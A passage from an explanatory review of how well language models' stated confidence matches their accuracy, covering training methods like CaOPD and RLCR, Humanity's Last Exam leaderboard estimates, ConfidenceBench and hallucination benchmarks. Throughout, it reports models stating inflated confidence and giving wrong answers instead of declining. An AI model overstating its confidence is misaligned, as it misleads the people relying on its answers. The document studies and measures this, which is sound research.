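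### Methods from 2026

Zhang and colleagues developed CaOPD, a similar correction for distillation. The student answers each training question several times without seeing the solution, and a program calculates the share of answers that are right. CaOPD then replaces the confidence number with this share, both in the student's response and in the material given to the teacher. If three of eight answers are right, the student learns to write 38%. It still learns its reasoning from the teacher.

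They compared CaOPD with RLCR, ordinary reinforcement learning and CAR, another 2026 method that penalises poor calibration in the reward. SDPO is the distillation method that CaOPD modifies in this test. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Science accuracy (%) | Science ECE (%) | Tool-use accuracy (%) | Tool-use ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.5 | 16.9 | 65.7 | 30.4 |
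| RLCR | 65.8 | 14.3 | 61.9 | 17.5 |
| CAR | 61.6 | 15.1 | 60.2 | 18.1 |
| SDPO | 80.6 | 15.7 | 66.2 | 29.8 |
| CaOPD | 80.3 | 14.1 | 70.9 | 13.3 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points here, compared with one point in Damani and colleagues' own test on HotpotQA. The derivation shows that a model earning the highest possible reward would not be less accurate, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a model. Zhang and colleagues had an interest in showing that their method was better, so an independent comparison would be useful. RLCR still had the lower calibration error in one of the four tests, on science questions with Olmo-3-7B.

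CaOPD trains a student model to state its success rate on the whole question, so a student that solves a problem three times out of eight learns to write 38% after both right and wrong answers. This can teach it which questions are hard, but not which of its attempts are wrong. RLCR instead scores each stated confidence against the answer that came with it, so a model can get a higher reward by noticing a mistake in a particular attempt.

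Calibration on new material also remained poor. Qwen3-8B trained on tool use with CaOPD had an expected calibration error of 35.8% on chemistry questions, compared with 59.9% when trained with SDFT.

Both methods need questions whose answers a program can check, so they are hard to apply to open problems and long proofs. For other tasks, Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the success rate from how well the student's answers agree. This is risky for questions at the limit of a model's ability, because repeated attempts often agree on the same wrong answer. The training would then teach the model to be confident in that answer.

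## Whether newer models are less overconfident

Newer models have much lower calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam than the models of 2024, but mainly because they answer more questions correctly. From spring 2025 to spring 2026, average stated confidence did not fall in the main Google, OpenAI or Anthropic models, and OpenAI's rose. In smaller tests, some newer Claude and Gemini models give much more informative confidence numbers than their predecessors, but on one task where old and new models are about equally accurate, the new ones are no better calibrated.

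### Estimating confidence from published errors

The leaderboard for the test by Phan and colleagues gives each model's accuracy and calibration error but not its mean confidence. If a model is overconfident at almost every level of confidence, its calibration error is close to its confidence gap, so a reader can estimate the missing number:

estimated mean confidence = accuracy + calibration error

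Han and colleagues published the true means for four OpenAI models, so the method can be checked against them. The estimates are 91% for o1, 93% for o3-mini, 75% for o4-mini and 54% for o3, each 1 to 3 points below the published mean.

For other models the estimate could be too high, because calibration error also grows when confidence varies from question to question regardless of whether the answers are correct. If GPT-5.4 Pro's confidence varied this way with a standard deviation of 20 points, its true mean confidence would be about 77%, not the estimated 82%. Models whose estimates are close to 100% have less room for such variation.

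In this table, the means for o1 and o3 are the published ones and the rest are estimates.

| Developer | Model | Released | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2024 | 2.7 | 89 | 92 |
| OpenAI | o1 | Dec 2024 | 8.0 | 83 | 93 (published) |
| OpenAI | o3 | Apr 2025 | 20.3 | 34 | 55 (published) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 25.3 | 50 | 75 |
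| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 2025 | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 2026 | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 4.1 | 84 | 88 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 7.8 | 75 | 83 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 4.6 | 88 | 93 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 21.6 | 72 | 94 |
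| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 37.5 | 57 | 95 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Apr 2026 | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |

The study that corrected the test's answer key ran some of the same models on the original text-only questions. Estimates from its figures are similar, at 96% for Gemini 3 Pro and 79% for Claude Opus 4.6.

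### Better answers, similar confidence

All four 2024 models in the table were used to filter the questions, so part of their low accuracy comes from that selection. A fairer comparison starts with each developer's first model in the table that wasn't used for filtering. All the confidence changes here are based on estimates.

| Comparison | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy (points) | Mean confidence (points) |
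|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | −21 | +25 | +4 |
| o3 to GPT-5.4 Pro | +4 | +24 | +28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.7 | −28 | +28 | 0 |

Gemini's calibration error fell entirely because its accuracy rose. At a given accuracy, a model is most overconfident when it states 100% confidence in every answer, and its calibration error then equals its share of wrong answers. That share was 78% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their actual calibration errors were 92% and 95% of these maximums, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly closer to being as overconfident as its accuracy allowed.

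OpenAI's o3 was much less confident than o1, but confidence rose again in its successors. Mean confidence was about 75% for GPT-5, about 20 points higher than for o3, and 82% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Because accuracy rose by nearly as much, GPT-5.4 Pro's calibration error is close to o3's. The Pro models use more computing power than the standard ones, so GPT-5.4 Pro is not quite comparable with GPT-5. On easy mathematics, o3's low confidence depended partly on the wording of the prompt, and later models may simply respond to the same wording differently.

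Claude's mean confidence stayed between about 80% and 83% while its accuracy rose from 8% to 36%. Opus models are larger than Sonnet models, which may explain some of the gain in accuracy. Still, since confidence hardly changed as accuracy rose, it probably depends little on how many of the questions the model can solve.

The same pattern appears across the leaderboard. In late November 2026 it listed 22 models with accuracy below 10%, and 17 models that were more accurate than o3 and had a published calibration error. Median accuracy was about 7% in the weaker group and 36% in the stronger group, while median estimated confidence was 88% in the weaker group and 82% in the stronger group. Only one of the 17 stronger models had a lower calibration error than o3.

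Some updates made models more accurate but worse calibrated. On the text-only questions in the test by Phan and colleagues, the original DeepSeek R1 got 8.5% right with a calibration error of 73%. The May 2025 version got 14.0% right with an error of 78%. Its estimated mean confidence therefore rose from 82% to 92%.

A model that gives fewer wrong answers at the same confidence is still an improvement for someone who asks questions like these. On such questions, Claude Opus 4.7 is about 47 points too confident, compared with 75 for Claude 4 Sonnet. But people tend to give better models harder problems, and a model whose confidence stays near 80% will be as overconfident on those as its predecessors were on easier ones. Newer models can also still be very overconfident. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an average 62% chance of solving open conjectures and solved 10% of them.

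Contamination may also have helped lower the errors, because the questions have been public since early 2025. If a model always stated 85% confidence and had memorised the answers to an extra 5% of the questions, its calibration error would fall by 5 points without any change in how it judges unfamiliar questions.

### The two highest scores

On 1 May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard. By late November, two later entries had higher accuracy. The first has 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. The second has 46.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 20%, the lowest on the leaderboard.

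The second entry is almost exactly as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its calibration error is 31 points lower, which shows that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. The second entry's mean confidence was probably no higher than about 70%, compared with Gemini's 97%, and could have been much lower, because some of its 20% calibration error might come from underconfidence.

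This result is the best evidence on the leaderboard that a strong model can state moderate confidence on hard questions, but it doesn't show that the model can tell which of its answers are right. A model that got 46.5% right and stated 66.5% confidence every time would have the same calibration error. At the same accuracy, stating 50% every time would reduce the error to 3.5%.

Calibration error has therefore become easier to reduce without better self-knowledge, because a constant confidence in the middle of the scale now nearly matches average accuracy. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, has also become easier to measure. With about 1,160 right answers and 1,340 wrong ones, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.5 would be about 0.02 either way, compared with 0.07 for GPT-4o. A leaderboard that published AUROC could show whether the second entry's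 moderate confidence tended to be higher when its answers were right.

The top entry's estimated mean confidence is about 94%. Its accuracy is close to that of two Claude models tested by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. In August 2026, the company reported scores of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5 on the test by Phan and colleagues. The top entry may be one of these models, but similar scores do not prove it. If it is, Claude's stated confidence rose by more than 10 points after Opus 4.7, following a long period of stability.

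### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, with four options each. The questions fall into four equal groups:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter
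- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

Each model answered every question three times. The prompt explained the confidence scale, with 50 for a coin flip and 25 for a random guess. A human volunteer also answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute for each.

The last column in the table is the Brier score you would get by using the model's overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. Useful confidence numbers should have a lower Brier score than this.

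| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8 | 16.9 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 11.0 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 9.6 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3 | 12.4 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5 | 14.1 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 6.9 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 19.8 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
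| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 | 8.6 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 18.8 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 34.4 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 74.9 | 7.8 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6 | 6.7 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8 | 7.6 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5 | 5.3 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

These results are more encouraging than the leaderboard's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 but had a clearly better Brier score, so higher accuracy does not explain the improvement. Sonnet 4's confidence numbers were worse than a constant forecast, Sonnet 4.5's were somewhat better and Sonnet 4.6's were much better. The Opus models improved in the same way. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the ECE rose slightly while the Brier score fell, which suggests that Opus 4.5 was better at separating right answers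 from wrong ones but not at choosing the right level of confidence.

Newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst Brier score, although it came out after the Gemini 2.5 models. Nearly all its confidence numbers were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Its poor score may be due to its small size. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model in a generation usually had the better Brier score, although the smaller GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and GPT-5 Nano (0.133) did better than GPT-5 with low reasoning effort.

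The three GPT-5 settings use the same model, so comparing them isolates the effect of reasoning effort. Standard effort had a better Brier score than low effort, but high effort did not improve it further. With only 200 questions, even the difference between low and standard could be due to chance.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a random guesser that always states 25% and so has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. This is a misleading standard, because a guesser that is wrong three times out of four, and says so, gets a fairly low score without knowing anything. Claude Opus 4.1 fell just short of it but was right more than two and a half times as often as the guesser, and its confidence numbers beat the constant forecast for its own accuracy. Only Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite did worse than their constant forecasts, and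 Gemini 2.5 Pro's difference is negligible.

The treatment of refusals may also have improved some models' scores. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models often declined to quote from books, mostly on copyright grounds. The researchers scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, a perfectly calibrated guess. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Random guesses with 90% confidence would have given those answers a mean Brier score of 0.61 instead of 0.19.

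Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four groups of questions. 76% of its answers were right, and its ECE implies that its mean confidence was between about 69% and 76%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it got only 34% right, but its mean confidence was probably higher, at an estimated 80%.

The unknowable questions help to explain this. Models usually stated about 25% confidence on them, although strong models got more than a quarter right, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. Models can therefore state low confidence when a question is plainly beyond them. But a question about hummingbird tendons or an obscure theorem does not look unanswerable in the same way. A model can reason its way to an answer, and nothing in the question shows that the answer is wrong.

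ConfidenceBench shows that some newer models use the confidence scale better on questions of ordinary difficulty. All the models got more than half the questions right, so the benchmark can't show how they behave on a test where they get nearly everything wrong.

### Equal accuracy, equal calibration error

If newer models are less overconfident for reasons other than higher accuracy, they should be better calibrated even on tasks where they are no more accurate than older models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) allows this comparison, although the study had a different purpose. Ten models judged whether a source text supported a claim, for 2,700 pairs of texts and claims, and gave their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 100.

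Hsiao compared a basic prompt with one that added a warning that the model had been "consistently overconfident" in the past and an instruction to argue for both answers before choosing. The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on true cases and its accuracy on false cases) and ECE calculated with equally sized bins.

| Model | Generation | Balanced accuracy, basic prompt (%) | ECE, basic prompt (%) | ECE, added warning and debate (%) |
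|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Older | 81.3 | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| o1 | Older | 80.6 | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Older | 81.7 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Newer | 82.4 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Newer | 81.3 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Older | 81.3 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Newer | 80.9 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Newer | 81.5 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Older | 80.7 | 17.7 | 13.5 |
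| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Newer | 83.3 | 13.1 | 11.2 |

All ten models had similar balanced accuracy, between 80% and 84%, and the newer ones were on average about as well calibrated as the older ones. With the basic prompt, the mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 11.3% for the older models and 11.0% for the newer ones. The error rose from one Claude Sonnet model to the next, and the Gemini line was the only one in which the newer model had a clearly lower error.

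The warning produced nearly all the improvement in calibration, and arguing for both sides had little effect. The warning contains no information about the claim itself, so it probably works by lowering confidence that is too high by default. It helped the older models somewhat more. With both the warning and the arguments for each side, mean ECE was 6.7% for the older models and 7.9% for the newer ones.

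These additions lowered the older models' balanced accuracy by an average of 1.8 points but raised the newer models' by 0.7. Hsiao concludes that prompting advice for one generation can fail on the next. Newer models need just as much correction to give better calibrated judgements, but they are easier to correct because the additions don't reduce their average accuracy.

Hsiao calls the two groups pre-2025 and post-2025, but the older group includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the paper's list dates to April and June 2025. The dividing line falls in the second half of 2025. The model is also given the relevant text and only has to judge a claim, which is a different task from answering a hard question.

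### Declining to answer

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests whether models decline questions they can't answer, without asking for a confidence number. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent generated them from academic and industry sources. There are two main measures:

index = percentage right − percentage wrong

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that are not right

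The second group includes wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals to answer. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 43.

This large rise does not show that models became better at declining to answer, because Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 67%. With an index of 43, that means about 24% of its responses were wrong and 9% were partly right or refusals. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 73% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was no higher than about 65%, so its hallucination rate was at most about 60%.

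The same calculation gives a rough comparison with Claude 4.1 Opus, which had an index of 4.8. That model would have had to get about 45% of the questions right to match Fable 5.1's hallucination rate. If it got fewer right, it declined to answer more often than Fable 5.1 when it didn't have the right answer.

However, a model can have a high hallucination rate without being overconfident. The index rewards a right answer as much as it penalises a wrong one, so a model scores best by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Suppose a model correctly judges that it has a 60% chance on each of 100 questions. It should answer all of them and will get about 40 wrong, which gives it an index of about 20 and a hallucination rate of 100%.

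A low rate isn't good evidence of ability either. The lowest, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined or only partly answered almost every question it didn't get right. To find out whether frontier models decline at the right confidence level, Artificial Analysis would need to ask for a confidence number with each answer and check whether the answers models withhold are the ones they rate below 50%.

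### Overconfidence in a safety index

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam also use its calibration results to rate models for safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists "Humanity's Last Exam - Miscalibration" as one of six tests in the center's Risk Index. Others measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and willingness to give false answers under pressure. The index averages the six scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. When it launched in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth.

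This ranking fits the leaderboard, where Gemini models are more confident than Claude models, but it is weak evidence about overconfidence. Miscalibration is one of six tests in the overall average, so a 12-point drop in a model's miscalibration score would improve its average by only two points, and differences on the other five could easily outweigh that.

The measure also counts gains in ability as gains in safety. If the index uses the same calibration error as the leaderboard, the 21-point fall in that error between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro would improve the average by 3.5 points, although Gemini's stated confidence did not fall. A safety index could avoid this by using a measure that does not automatically improve with accuracy, such as AUROC, or by choosing questions for each model so that all models get the same share right.

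### Comparisons that mix different tests

Many published scores for Humanity's Last Exam can't be added to the series in the first table, partly because some models had access to tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* gives GPT-5.4 Pro an accuracy of 58.7%, compared with 44.3% on Scale Labs' leaderboard, where models work without tools. Adding the published calibration error of 38% to the higher accuracy would give an estimated mean confidence of 97% instead of 82%. A model that can search the web also has different grounds for confidence, since it may have found a source that confirms its answer.

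Measured calibration can also depend on which questions a model answers. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* uses an earlier version of the exam, with 2,700 questions, from before the organisers' corrections. Models without image input answer only the text-only questions. Kimi K2 got 4.7% of these right, with a calibration error of 82%. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, got 24.4% right on the full test, with an error of 67%. The accuracy gain is probably real, but the different questions could explain part of the change in calibration.

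Figures for a single model can vary. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy is 38.3% according to a University of Sydney article (2026) and 37.5% according to Scale Labs. In March 2026, the leaderboard for the test by Phan and colleagues listed Gemini 3.1 Pro with 45.9% accuracy and an error of 50%, and by May both figures had risen slightly. These differences are too small to affect the trends here, but they would matter when comparing two models a point apart.

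The series may be hard to extend to the newest models. The original leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy, 46.1%, but not its calibration error. In October 2026 Scale Labs was featuring a different version, Humanity's Last Exam (Diamond), whose margins of error imply about 1,000 questions. Its top three scores were 60.6%, 55.0% and, for Gemini 4 Argon, 53.2%, and it didn't list calibration errors either. Gemini 4 Argon's score can't be compared directly with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 46.4%, because the questions differ, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether Google's newest model still states more than 90% confidence in nearly every answer.
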